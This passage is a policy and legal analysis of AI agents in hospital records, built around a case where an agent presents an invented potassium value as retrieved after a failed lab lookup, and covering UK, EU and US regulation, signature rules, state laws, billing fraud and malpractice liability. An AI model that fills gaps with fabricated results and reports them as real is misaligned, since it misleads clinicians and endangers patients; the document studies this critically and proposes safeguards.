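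The AI Act adds few requirements for tools that are not high-risk. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in July from an obligation to ensure that understanding.

### The British approach to generative tools

Great Britain applies the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on an older EU directive, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR. On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance on speech-based AI tools. The guidance is mainly about scribes, but several of its nine examples also read from the patient's record or act on it.

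Example 5, a tool that drafts a discharge summary or letter from record data and the consultation, is not a device as long as it only presents existing information for a clinician to review. A tool that turns a conversation into structured entries for medication lists or order sets is also not a device, even if it flags potentially missing data. This helps keep gaps from being filled silently, because a maker can have the tool add "no potassium result found" to a draft without turning the product into a device.

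Two examples count as devices. One is a tool that retrieves test results and suggests diagnoses. The other is an agent that saves its notes without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. A plain summariser also becomes a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

Under MHRA guidance, unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new intended purpose, so a tool that is not a medical device does not become one by inventing a result in a discharge letter. But the agency expects makers to anticipate hallucination as a known hazard and to reduce the risk through design before relying on warnings, which it calls "the lowest level of risk reduction". A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" would therefore be a poor fix for a search tool that discards error messages. The guidance is not itself legally enforceable, however,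 and it leaves the safe use of non-device products to others.

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objected to the decision. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the college notes that suppliers previously had to register as makers of Class I devices to join the NHS list of approved scribes. It argues that summarisers influence clinical decisions, whatever their makers call them, because they select what is important enough to include. It also expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospital trusts.

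The loss of Class I registration has a limited effect, since no outside body certifies ordinary Class I software before sale. The college's point about marketing is a stronger objection, because two products that use the same model and fill gaps in the same way can have different legal status because of a sentence on a website. Two weeks after the guidance was published, England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, had launched an investigation, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

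### Safety standards that apply to non-devices too

In England, the NHS has its own clinical safety standards for digital products, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states that safety requirements apply to every digital product used in the NHS, whether or not it is a medical device. The hospital appoints a Clinical Safety Officer and prepares a safety case (the argument that the product is safe enough to use), a hazard log and a monitoring plan. It should also obtain the manufacturer's safety case.

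Suppliers must still comply during a pilot, which NHS England limits to four months. NHS England also runs a registry of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. A listing is therefore not evidence that anyone has tested what the product writes when a lookup fails.

NHS England and the MHRA wrote jointly to hospital trusts on the day the MHRA guidance appeared. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) holds users responsible for reviewing and approving output before anyone relies on it for care. It also tells boards to secure contractual rights to audit compliance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

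### A hazard log entry for a filled gap

NHS England lists missing information and incorrect information among the hazards of AI scribes. A filled gap combines them, because the information is missing but the note appears complete. A hazard log that lists them separately may give "clinician reviews the draft" as the control for both, although the reviewer has no sign that anything is wrong. A filled gap should therefore have its own entry. The entry below illustrates the potassium case and is not an official template.

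| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Agent presents a potassium value as retrieved when the lookup gave no usable result |
| Causes | Timeout, empty search, pending result or shortened list; error message not passed to the model; template that accepts only a number |
| Possible harm | Doctor prescribes digoxin to a patient with untreated low potassium; dangerous heart rhythm or death |
| Initial risk | Severity: death possible. Likelihood: unknown until tested on this hospital's system |
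| Maker's controls | Software copies numbers directly from the record, shows their date and source, and writes "not retrieved" after a failed lookup |
| Hospital's controls | Doctor opens the laboratory result before signing a digoxin order; staff compare a monthly sample of notes with laboratory records |
| Evidence | Results of tests with deliberately interrupted lookups, repeated after each model update |
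| Remaining risk | A real value from the wrong patient or date may still look valid |
| Responsible | Maker's safety lead for the design; hospital's Clinical Safety Officer for use |

The entry in the fourth row is "unknown" because no published rate would support "rare." Under the evidence row, the maker and the hospital must find out the rate before doctors start using the agent.

### The four products under three regimes

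The table compares the four products from the US analysis, again assuming that each works as its maker designed it.

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart search with date and source | Not a device | Not a device if it only retrieves | Not a device if it only retrieves |
| Pre-visit summary for a clinician | Usually not a device | Disputed; a device if it recommends care | Not a device if it only presents existing information |
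| Agent that drafts the digoxin order | Device if it selects the drug or dose | Same, at least Class IIa and high-risk AI | Same, possibly only Class I |
| Patient-facing record assistant | Not a device if it only stores and displays | Same; a device if it interprets results for care | Same; a device if it offers a diagnosis |

The US and EU differ most on the pre-visit summary. If the summary adds "consider checking potassium before starting digoxin" and displays its reasons, it can still qualify as non-device CDS in the US. In the EU, the recommendation makes it a device in at least Class IIa, so its maker must satisfy a notified body now and the AI Act's logging rules later. The maker could avoid both requirements by removing the advice, but the summary would then be less useful and no less likely to contain an invented potassium result.

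The digoxin agent is a device in London, Dublin and Belfast if it selects the dose, but the level of scrutiny differs. Britain's older rules put diagnostic software in Class IIa when it allows "direct diagnosis", which MHRA says includes providing decisive information for a diagnosis. Other software is usually Class I. A maker could argue that choosing a dose is not diagnosis, and so avoid an outside assessment in London that it would need in Dublin or Belfast. MHRA sets a lower threshold for products aimed at patients, where even an indicative diagnosis may be enough for Class IIa.

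Among these device and AI rules, only the EU AI Act expressly requires the system to log its own operation. US privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but these records need not show what a model wrote after a failed search. NHS England calls for auditing and record-keeping and suggests asking suppliers how long they keep each type of data, but sets no minimum period. Until August 2028, a hospital in any of these places that wants the agent's logs should require them in its contract with the maker.

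## What may be signed into the medical record, and by whom

In a US hospital, a responsible person must sign every entry in a patient's chart, including entries drafted by software, whether or not that software is a medical device. That signature is often the last check before a value the software invented, such as a potassium level, becomes part of the record. The rules on signatures, which are older than clinical agents, are strict about who must sign but give little detail about how the signer should check a value.

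### What makes a chart entry valid

Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet conditions that include rules for medical records. Under eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, every entry must be "legible, complete, dated, timed, and authenticated" by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. Authenticating an entry means signing it and vouching for it. The same regulation, in a copy published by ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, requires records to be "accurately written".

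The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explains the signature rule to hospital inspectors in *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). CMS revised many parts of its hospital guidance in *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), but this rule is not on the list of changes. Several of its requirements affect agents:

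- The author must take "a specific action" to verify responsibility for the entry and "that the entry is accurate".
- Nobody may hand a signature stamp or authentication code to another individual.
- A clinician cannot authenticate an entry that he or she cannot yet review, a practice CMS calls auto-authentication.
- Failing to object to an entry by a deadline does not count as signing it.

A doctor who signs "K 4.1 mmol/L, today" therefore vouches that the potassium was 4.1, not just that he or she read the sentence. But CMS does not specify what the doctor must do to sign, so a hospital could accept a click on "Sign", which does not require opening the laboratory results.

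Inspectors are unlikely to catch the error either. CMS tells them to sample records and check that entries are legible, complete, dated, timed and signed after they are created. The procedure for this rule does not include comparing a value in a note with the laboratory's result. An invented potassium value could help a note pass by making it look complete.

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, has its own standards for complete, accurate and authenticated records. Its *Updated Accreditation Manual* (2025) reports that surveyors recorded 168 hospital findings about completeness and accuracy between May 2024 and May 2025, but the count does not separate missing information from false information. In September 2025, the commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued AI guidance that recommends local validation and monitoring (American Hospital Association, *Joint Commission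 unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). A hospital could use that validation to test what its agent writes after a failed lookup.

### Why an agent cannot be the author

An agent can be the source of a value, but it can't be the "person responsible" for an entry because it has no licence and no medical board can discipline it. Someone who can be held accountable for the value has to adopt it.

Medicare applies the same principle to human scribes. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Scribe FAQ* quotes the Medicare manual as saying that scribes "are not providers of items or services" and that the treating clinician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) adds that nobody needs to document who transcribed an entry. A July 2025 update clarified that clinicians must also sign records transcribed by AI,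 according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*.

Rules about transcription suit an ambient scribe better than an agent. National Government Services, a contractor that processes Medicare claims, lets scribes record only what the clinician dictates, not "any independent notes". In the potassium case, nobody dictated the 4.1. ACEP does allow a scribe to gather laboratory results for a doctor, but that means passing on existing results.

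A medical student is a closer comparison to an agent, because both can collect information independently and write it up. CMS lets a physician rely on a student's note without rewriting it if the physician reviews and verifies it. A physician who doubts a potassium value can ask the student where it came from. With an agent, the physician needs a link to the laboratory result or a log of the search, because the agent's explanation could also be invented.

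Medicare does not require notes to name the transcriber, so a signed note may not show that software wrote it. Joint Commission's *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes* lists scribes' use of the physician's login as a safety issue. Hospitals can avoid the same issue with agents by giving each one its own account, so that the EHR can distinguish the agent's draft from the doctor's edits.

### Three routes into the chart

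A potassium value supplied by an AI agent can reach a doctor through a drafted note, a structured field or a temporary display, and the person who vouches for it depends on the route.

| Route | Who vouches for the 4.1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor signs a note that the agent drafted | The doctor | One signature covers values that the doctor may not have checked |
| The agent writes directly to a structured field | Nobody, until a responsible person authenticates it | Other software may treat the value as a laboratory result |
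| The agent shows a summary that the EHR does not store | Nobody | The chart holds no trace of the value |

UTHealth Houston's compliance article *Introducing – The AI Scribe* suggests that clinicians attest that they have "reviewed and verified that this documentation accurately reflects the encounter". That wording suits a scribe's note, but an agent may also add a potassium value that nobody mentioned during the visit, and a doctor could sign the attestation in good faith without having checked it. A better attestation for an agent's note would name the check, for example "I compared the potassium value with the laboratory result." The software should not insert that sentence automatically, or it will become another unverified statement in the record.

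A potassium result normally reaches its structured field from the laboratory's system, and the laboratory is responsible for it. If an agent enters 4.1 in that field under a doctor's login, the chart will show that the doctor vouched for a value he or she has never seen. The ban on sharing authentication codes refers to "another individual", so it may not cover software, but CMS's rule against auto-authentication fits this case well. Giving the agent its own account at least identifies the source, but a person must still take responsibility for the entry. A review queue that accepts entries after 24 hours unless somebody objects would not meet CMS's rule, because failing to object to an entry does not count as signing it.

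A false value in a structured field can also suppress the low-potassium alert for digoxin prescriptions. The simplest protection is to bar agents from writing to laboratory fields. For orders, hospitals can apply to agents the Joint Commission's advice on scribes who lack authority to submit them, which is to leave the order pending until an authorised clinician has verified it.

**Temporary display.** CMS's rules cover entries in the record, and a summary that disappears when the doctor closes the window is probably not an entry. Suppose the summary gives a potassium of 4.1 when the laboratory reported 2.9, and the doctor reads it and signs the digoxin order. The signature covers the drug and the dose but not the reason for thinking them safe. The chart will later show the 2.9 result followed by a digoxin prescription, as if the doctor had ignored it. Only a log of what the screen displayed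 could show that the doctor saw 4.1.

The doctor might also write "labs reviewed" in a progress note. CMS accepts such an acknowledgement, in a signed and timed note, as proof that a practitioner reviewed a laboratory printout. A doctor who has read only the agent's summary has not reviewed the printout, so "labs reviewed" would be inaccurate even if every number in the summary were right.

### Copied notes and templated examinations

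Hospitals already have experience with signed text that nobody verified. Many doctors start today's note by copying forward yesterday's, and some templates insert normal examination findings that the doctor is supposed to change where necessary. If the doctor forgets to edit the text, the chart lists an old problem as current or records a heart examination that never took place. UTHealth Houston compares AI scribes with copy-forward, templates and cloned notes, and calls AI documentation "the next generation" of the same integrity problems.

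Text from an agent is comparable to copied text when it comes to responsibility. A doctor who signs a paragraph vouches for it, whether it was copied or written by an agent. A hospital with a policy on copied text can therefore extend it to agents on the same principle.

Values that an agent fills in are harder to check than copied or templated ones, though. Software can trace a copied potassium value to its original elsewhere in the chart, such as an earlier letter, by searching for matching text, but a value filled in by an agent has no original to find. A template's default findings are the same for every patient, so a hospital can review them in advance and delete the risky ones, whereas an agent may invent a different value each time.

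These differences affect what an auditor should look for. UTHealth Houston lists identical note structures and very rapid sign-off among the warning signs in audit data. Identical structures may reveal cloned notes but would not reveal an invented potassium value. Rapid sign-off can show that nobody had time to check the note, but not which values are false.

### What Texas and Rhode Island require

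State laws on AI in medical records mostly require clinicians to tell patients about it, to review its output, or both. Whether a law covers gaps filled by AI depends on its exact wording.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI "for diagnostic purposes", which include recommending a diagnosis or course of treatment based on a patient's record. Practitioners must disclose this use to patients and review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

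As introduced, the Texas bill required practitioners to review AI-derived information "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before entering it in the record. A House analysis of a later version still described a duty to ensure that the data was accurate. The final law omits both the express accuracy requirement and the requirement to check before entry. A doctor who signed the false 4.1 without opening the laboratory results would have had little defence under the original wording. Under the enacted law, whether that doctor complied depends on how thorough a review the board's standards require.

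The law's scope is uncertain too. An agent that recommends a digoxin dose from the chart is clearly used for diagnostic purposes as Texas defines them, but one that only fetches a potassium result may not be. A separate provision might cover both, because it requires reasonable safeguards for the "integrity" of health record information. An invented result damages a record's integrity in the ordinary sense, but the provision uses data security terms, and a hospital could argue that it covers only tampering and data loss. Civil penalties reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one, and regulators can take disciplinary action after three violations.

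Texas also has a broader disclosure law, HB 149, which Hendershot Cowart's *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare* discusses alongside SB 1188. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, since January 2026 providers have had to tell patients clearly about AI in diagnosis or treatment when care begins, with limited exceptions for emergencies.

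Rhode Island's June 2026 law applies to providers and facilities that use AI "to document in-person or telehealth visits". They must tell patients that they use AI solely for this purpose, and once the visit is over they must check the accuracy of the text it produced. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) reproduces the operative clause, which is one sentence long. The bill originally required only the notice. In March, Larkin (2026), the director of the state health department, asked legislators to add that the provider is responsible for reviewing the text.

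The physician who writes as hitdoc (2026), in *The Feed*, objects that the law prescribes no form of notice, requires no timestamped attestation or audit trail, and sets no penalty. The journal JUCM reports that the law also requires an opt-out process, but the clause does not mention one.

Unlike Texas's law, Rhode Island's explicitly mentions accuracy, but it covers only the documentation of visits. It may not cover a referral letter drafted a week later or a summary prepared before the patient arrives. It also allows a doctor to review the note after the visit, by which time the pharmacy may have dispensed the digoxin.

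A second Rhode Island law, on mental health care, divides responsibility differently. It bars licensed professionals from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, but they are not responsible for "vendor-controlled system designs, algorithms, or outputs", according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). That exemption is hard to reconcile with a signature that vouches for an entry's accuracy, because signing the output makes it the professional's own entry.

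### Whether notice would have exposed the false value

Telling the patient about the agent would probably not have prevented the digoxin error. The doctor already knew an agent had prepared the note. A patient with online access to test results might have compared the note with the laboratory's result of 2.9, but probably only after the doctor had signed the prescription.

Telling patients that AI drafts their notes is more useful for catching errors about facts they know themselves. They may read the notes more carefully and spot an invented habit or diagnosis, such as the drug use in the Australian patient's letter.

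A review for accuracy would have exposed the false potassium value if the doctor had opened the laboratory results. But neither state specifies what the reviewer must compare the text with, so a doctor could reread the note, find it plausible and believe they had complied. A notice beside the value, such as "potassium not retrieved", would have been far more effective than a general statement that the hospital uses AI, but neither the Texas bill nor the Rhode Island clause requires such a notice.

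### When an invented finding supports a bill

Medicare can refuse payment if the record lacks a required signature, but a signed note can still support a false claim. An invented finding may support a diagnosis that raises the payment, as an invented low haemoglobin could for anaemia. It may also make a visit look more complex. The price of many US visits depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were, which is judged partly by the test results the doctor reviewed.

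In the potassium case, "K 4.1 mmol/L, today" could count as a reviewed test even though the doctor had reviewed nothing. But one normal result would often leave the price unchanged. Auditors looking for inflated bills would then have no reason to select this note, even though the error could kill the patient.

Insurers have begun to examine AI-assisted billing. hitdoc describes a Blue Cross Blue Shield audit of the hospitals that adopted AI-assisted coding fastest. The share of patients coded with anaemia from acute blood loss rose from roughly 4% to over 12% in under three years, while transfusion rates stayed the same. At the hospital with the sharpest rise, fewer than one in five of the coded cases met the criteria for the diagnosis. hitdoc attributes the rise to software picking up real but minor drops in blood values, and doctors signing the resulting diagnoses. The audit shows that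 doctors can sign diagnoses suggested by software, and hospitals can bill for them, many times before anyone objects, but it is not evidence that software filled gaps in patient records.

The False Claims Act (31 U.S.C. 3729 to 3733), the main federal law on false bills, applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. The penalty is generally three times the government's loss, plus a fixed sum for each claim. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud, but an innocent mistake or ordinary negligence is not enough for liability.

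The same invented finding can therefore have different consequences depending on what people knew.

| Situation | Likely position on knowledge |
|---|---|
| A doctor checks the note against the chart but misses one invented finding | Mistake or negligence, so probably no liability under the Act |
| A doctor signs dozens of notes within seconds of opening them | Possible reckless disregard |
| A hospital's own tests show that the agent invents findings, and it keeps billing from unchecked notes | Strong evidence of reckless disregard or actual knowledge |
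| An agent maker knows that its product invents billable findings and hides this from hospitals | Possible liability for causing false claims |

The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. An internal email warning that the agent makes up laboratory results could therefore be important evidence. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay, a requirement the Court called demanding in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A false potassium value that did not affect the price or the need for the service might fail that test. Breaching the hospital record-keeping rules does not automatically make a claim false.

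A hospital can also become liable after an innocent mistake. Once a provider identifies a Medicare overpayment, it generally has 60 days to report and return the money, although it can suspend the deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith. Knowingly keeping the money can breach the False Claims Act even if nobody knew the bill was wrong when it was submitted. Staff who correct an invented finding in the chart therefore need to tell the billing department, which can check whether any claim relied on that finding.

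## When the clinician who relied on the value is liable

If an invented potassium value leads to a patient's injury, the patient can bring a malpractice (professional negligence) claim against the clinician who relied on it. US malpractice law is mostly state law, so the details vary. Unutzer's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* lists four elements that a patient typically has to prove.

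| Element | What the patient must prove | In the potassium case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The clinician owed the patient a duty of care | The doctor was treating the patient |
| Breach | The care fell below the standard of care | The doctor started digoxin without opening the laboratory results |
| Causation | The breach caused the injury | The laboratory had filed a result of 2.9, which a check would have shown |
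| Damage | The patient suffered an injury that the law compensates | A dangerous heart rhythm, or death |

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. Each side usually calls doctors as expert witnesses to describe it, and the jury decides whom to believe.

A doctor who is treating a patient rarely disputes owing a duty of care, and that duty extends to medical records. Courts across the country have held that physicians must prepare these competently, according to Unutzer. A doctor who signs "K 4.1 mmol/L, today" and then prescribes digoxin could therefore breach the duty twice, in the note and in the prescription.

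Damage is also easy to show here, but requiring it rules out claims over many filled gaps. If a pharmacist had noticed the 2.9 and stopped the order, the doctor would have made the same mistake, but the patient would have no claim. The London man's evening of worry about a false diabetes diagnosis would probably not support a malpractice claim in most US states either.

A patient might also argue that the doctor should have disclosed the agent before treatment. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) conclude that informed consent law rarely supports this argument, because physicians generally have no duty under it to disclose that AI helped them form a recommendation. State disclosure laws like the one in Texas are separate. The patient's case would therefore depend mainly on breach and causation.

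### What courts have decided so far

No court is known to have ruled on whether a clinician is liable for relying on a value that an AI agent invented. In September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported no public malpractice cases even for AI scribes, which are more common than agents. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer it interviewed, warned that the lack of public cases "doesn't mean there are zero", since malpractice suits take a long time to work through the courts.

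The existing cases don't address whether a clinician is liable for relying on a value that an AI agent silently filled in. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, from the American Medical Association, reports a Washington judge's decision about access to exam-room audio. In California, patients have filed proposed class actions that accuse three health systems of recording visits without consent.

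With so few precedents, researchers have turned to mock juries. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave participants simulated cases about radiologists. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI tool had flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, and 78.7% did when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

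Agreeing with the software may not protect the doctor in the potassium case, because the chart also held a correct result that contradicted the software, and the doctor never opened it. A jury could see that as much like ignoring the AI warning in Bernstein's cases.

Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, because a tool that raises false alarms is easier to disbelieve. The same information could hurt a doctor who relied on a value the agent had filled in. If the hospital had told its staff that the agent sometimes invents results, the patient's lawyer would ask why the doctor trusted that value.

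### Three clinicians and one false value

The same 4.1 can reach three doctors in different ways, and they would not have equally good defences.

Suppose the agent displayed the filled-in potassium value in a temporary summary window and the doctor then signed the digoxin order. The doctor put nothing false in the chart, so the alleged breach is starting the drug without confirming the potassium. The patient's expert would point out that low potassium is a known risk with digoxin and that the doctor could have opened the laboratory result in a few clicks. The doctor would reply that reading the summary was a check, made with a tool the hospital had supplied for that purpose. That argument is reasonable, but the doctor would need the agent's log to prove what the summary displayed.

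The doctor who signed the note has the same problem with the prescription and a second one with the record. An expert witness can cite Medicare's rule that a signature vouches for an entry as evidence of what competent doctors do, although the rule governs hospitals and breaking it does not automatically prove negligence. The signed note helps the doctor in one way, by showing why digoxin seemed safe.

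The clinician who signs a note may not be the one who prescribes from it. A resident might sign the admission note, and a cardiologist might order digoxin after reading it. The resident could still be liable, because other clinicians predictably rely on the chart.

That evening a third doctor reads the note, sees a potassium of 4.1 with a colleague's signature, and orders the next dose. Nothing in the note shows that software filled in the value. This doctor has the best defence of the three, because hospitals work in shifts and care would stall if every doctor had to re-verify each signed entry.

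That defence would weaken if the 2.9 appeared on the ordering screen, or if the patient already had nausea and an abnormal heart tracing. It would also weaken if the doctor used the morning's value several days later, since potassium can change within hours.

If the later doctor is not negligent, the patient can still sue the doctor who signed the false entry. A colleague's foreseeable reliance on that entry does not usually break the chain of causation between it and the injury. Unutzer considers the risk greater where patients see many different clinicians, who depend heavily on earlier notes.

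### Whether the signer answers for every word

Sarah Matt, a practising physician and editorial adviser to the trade journal *Medical Economics*, argues that clinicians are responsible for whatever they sign, whether they, a resident or an AI tool wrote it (Shryock, 2026, *Your AI scribe is saving you time*). Shryock adds that legal commentators reach the same result through the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which makes the directing physician responsible for errors that he or she could have caught.

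The practical case for holding the signer liable is that the signer is often the last person who can compare the note with the chart before the drug reaches the patient, and knows which values matter for the decision. Doctors would also have less reason to read the software's drafts if they could avoid liability by blaming it.

The captain-of-the-ship doctrine adds little to that case, though. Courts developed it for surgeons and their operating-room staff, and many states have since rejected or narrowed it. Even in its full form, it covers only errors the doctor could have caught, and it doesn't specify how carefully a doctor has to check for them.

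The opposing view is that clinicians ordinarily rely on values in a chart, and that a filled gap gives them no cue to check it. Matt's description of the problem supports this: "Errors that look wrong get caught. Errors that look right get signed." Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, also doubts that review will catch the remaining errors. He told *Medical Economics* that after 49 perfect notes, no human will be fully attentive to the fiftieth.

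The AMA wants legal protection for doctors. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA argued in an October 2026 issue brief that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided".

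In one of the AMA's examples, an AI system makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. This resembles the potassium case, but it better fits a risk score built from data the doctor can't see, because the doctor in the potassium case could have verified the input by opening one result.

Ordinary practice is also a weaker defence for the first two doctors than for the third. Doctors normally rely on entries from the laboratory or a colleague, but the first two doctors knew they were reading an agent's draft. Matt acknowledges that many frontline clinicians had no say in adopting the tools but does not accept this as an excuse.

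A court could accept parts of both views by asking whether the doctor had a reason to check the particular value. When digoxin is involved, the doctor has a reason to check no matter how convincing the note looks, but nothing about a sprained ankle would prompt a doctor to check an invented sodium result. A court could find a doctor negligent for signing the ankle note only if it expected doctors to check everything.

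### What trials show about clinicians' checking

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI* in spring 2026, to test how well physicians catch errors in AI advice. The details are in their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

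| Measure | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the flawed cases. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

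The physicians averaged 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than a doctor spends on one potassium value. They had recent training and could ignore the AI. A promise that "the clinician will check" therefore looks like a weak safeguard.

However, the trial was small and used written cases and a model that is now old. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, a much higher rate than would be expected in a working product. The task also differed from checking a filled-in value. A doctor can recognise a bad diagnosis by thinking about the case, but not a false potassium value that falls in the normal range. The doctor can, however, check that value in seconds by opening the laboratory result, whereas the physicians in the trial could not look up the correct answer.

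Experienced specialists can also be misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers. The initial run of correct suggestions resembles Wachter's 49 perfect notes.

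Researchers at Columbia's DBMI found that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement (*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). A doctor who reads an agent's draft before opening the chart is in the same position. Deference also grows as an output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

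However, there is some evidence against wholesale copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where an analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This does not show whether a doctor would notice one false number, because one number would barely change the overall character of a note.

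Visible warnings seem to help physicians who use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Other models could not rate an invented potassium value of 4.1 this way, because that value is plausible.

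Both sides could use these trials in court. The doctor's lawyer would argue that a competent physician can miss this kind of error. The patient's lawyer would answer that the published trials had made the risk known to the profession, and that failing to open the laboratory results is different from missing a subtle error in a recommendation.

### What checking would cost

Reasonable care depends partly on how burdensome a precaution is. In an illustrative case, a doctor sees 20 patients a day, the agent's note for each contains 20 values, and comparing one value with its source takes 15 seconds.

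- **Checking everything:** 20 × 20 × 15 seconds = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes a day.
- **Checking only values without a source link:** if 5% of the 400 values lack a link, 20 × 15 seconds = 300 seconds, or 5 minutes a day.

Shryock cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which AI scribes saved about 16 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours with patients. If an agent saved a similar amount, full checking would take six times as long as the time saved, and the hospital would be better off without the agent. Checking only the unlinked values would take less than a third of the time saved.

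The 5-minute approach works only if the software creates each link from the record it actually retrieved. If the language model writes the links itself, it can invent a link as easily as it can invent a potassium value. A link also does not prove that a value belongs to the right patient or the right day. If the product has no links, the doctor must either use the 100-minute option or choose which values to check.

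American courts sometimes analyse precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Courts usually decide malpractice cases by professional standards instead, but the formula helps show which checks are worth making.

Suppose a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, so a 15-second check costs $0.83, and a serious injury counts as a $1 million loss. Suppose also that one value in 1,000 is false and that no false value has a source link. If 5% of all values lack a link, one in 50 of those is false.

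| Value | Chance that it is false | Chance of serious injury if it is false | Expected loss that a check avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 |
| Average value without a source link | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | $2 |
| Potassium before digoxin, if the product has no links | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $10 |

On these assumptions, checking an average value is not worthwhile, but the other two checks are clearly justified. The real probabilities are unknown, and a higher rate of false values could make even the first check worthwhile. Still, the example supports a workable rule that doctors should open the source of any value that has no link or that a dangerous decision depends on.

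The 100 minutes needed to check all 400 values may not protect the doctor in the potassium case, because the patient's lawyer only has to argue that the doctor should have spent 15 seconds checking the potassium result before starting digoxin. Although the doctor could not have known which of the 400 values was false, the doctor did know that a wrong potassium value could be dangerous for a patient taking digoxin.

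A doctor might argue that colleagues don't open the result either. In most states, customary practice carries great weight in malpractice cases, but it is not always a complete defence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for omitting a cheap and harmless glaucoma test, even though their profession did not routinely give it to patients under 40. Few courts have followed that decision.

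Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could improve prospective jurors' view of whether a doctor had met the duty of care, although Bettelheim questions whether doctors can find the time. Lawyers increasingly see a one-click statement that the doctor reviewed the note as weak evidence of a real review. A record that the doctor opened the potassium result at 09:14, before signing the order at 09:16, would be much stronger evidence.

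### Causation when the true value was available

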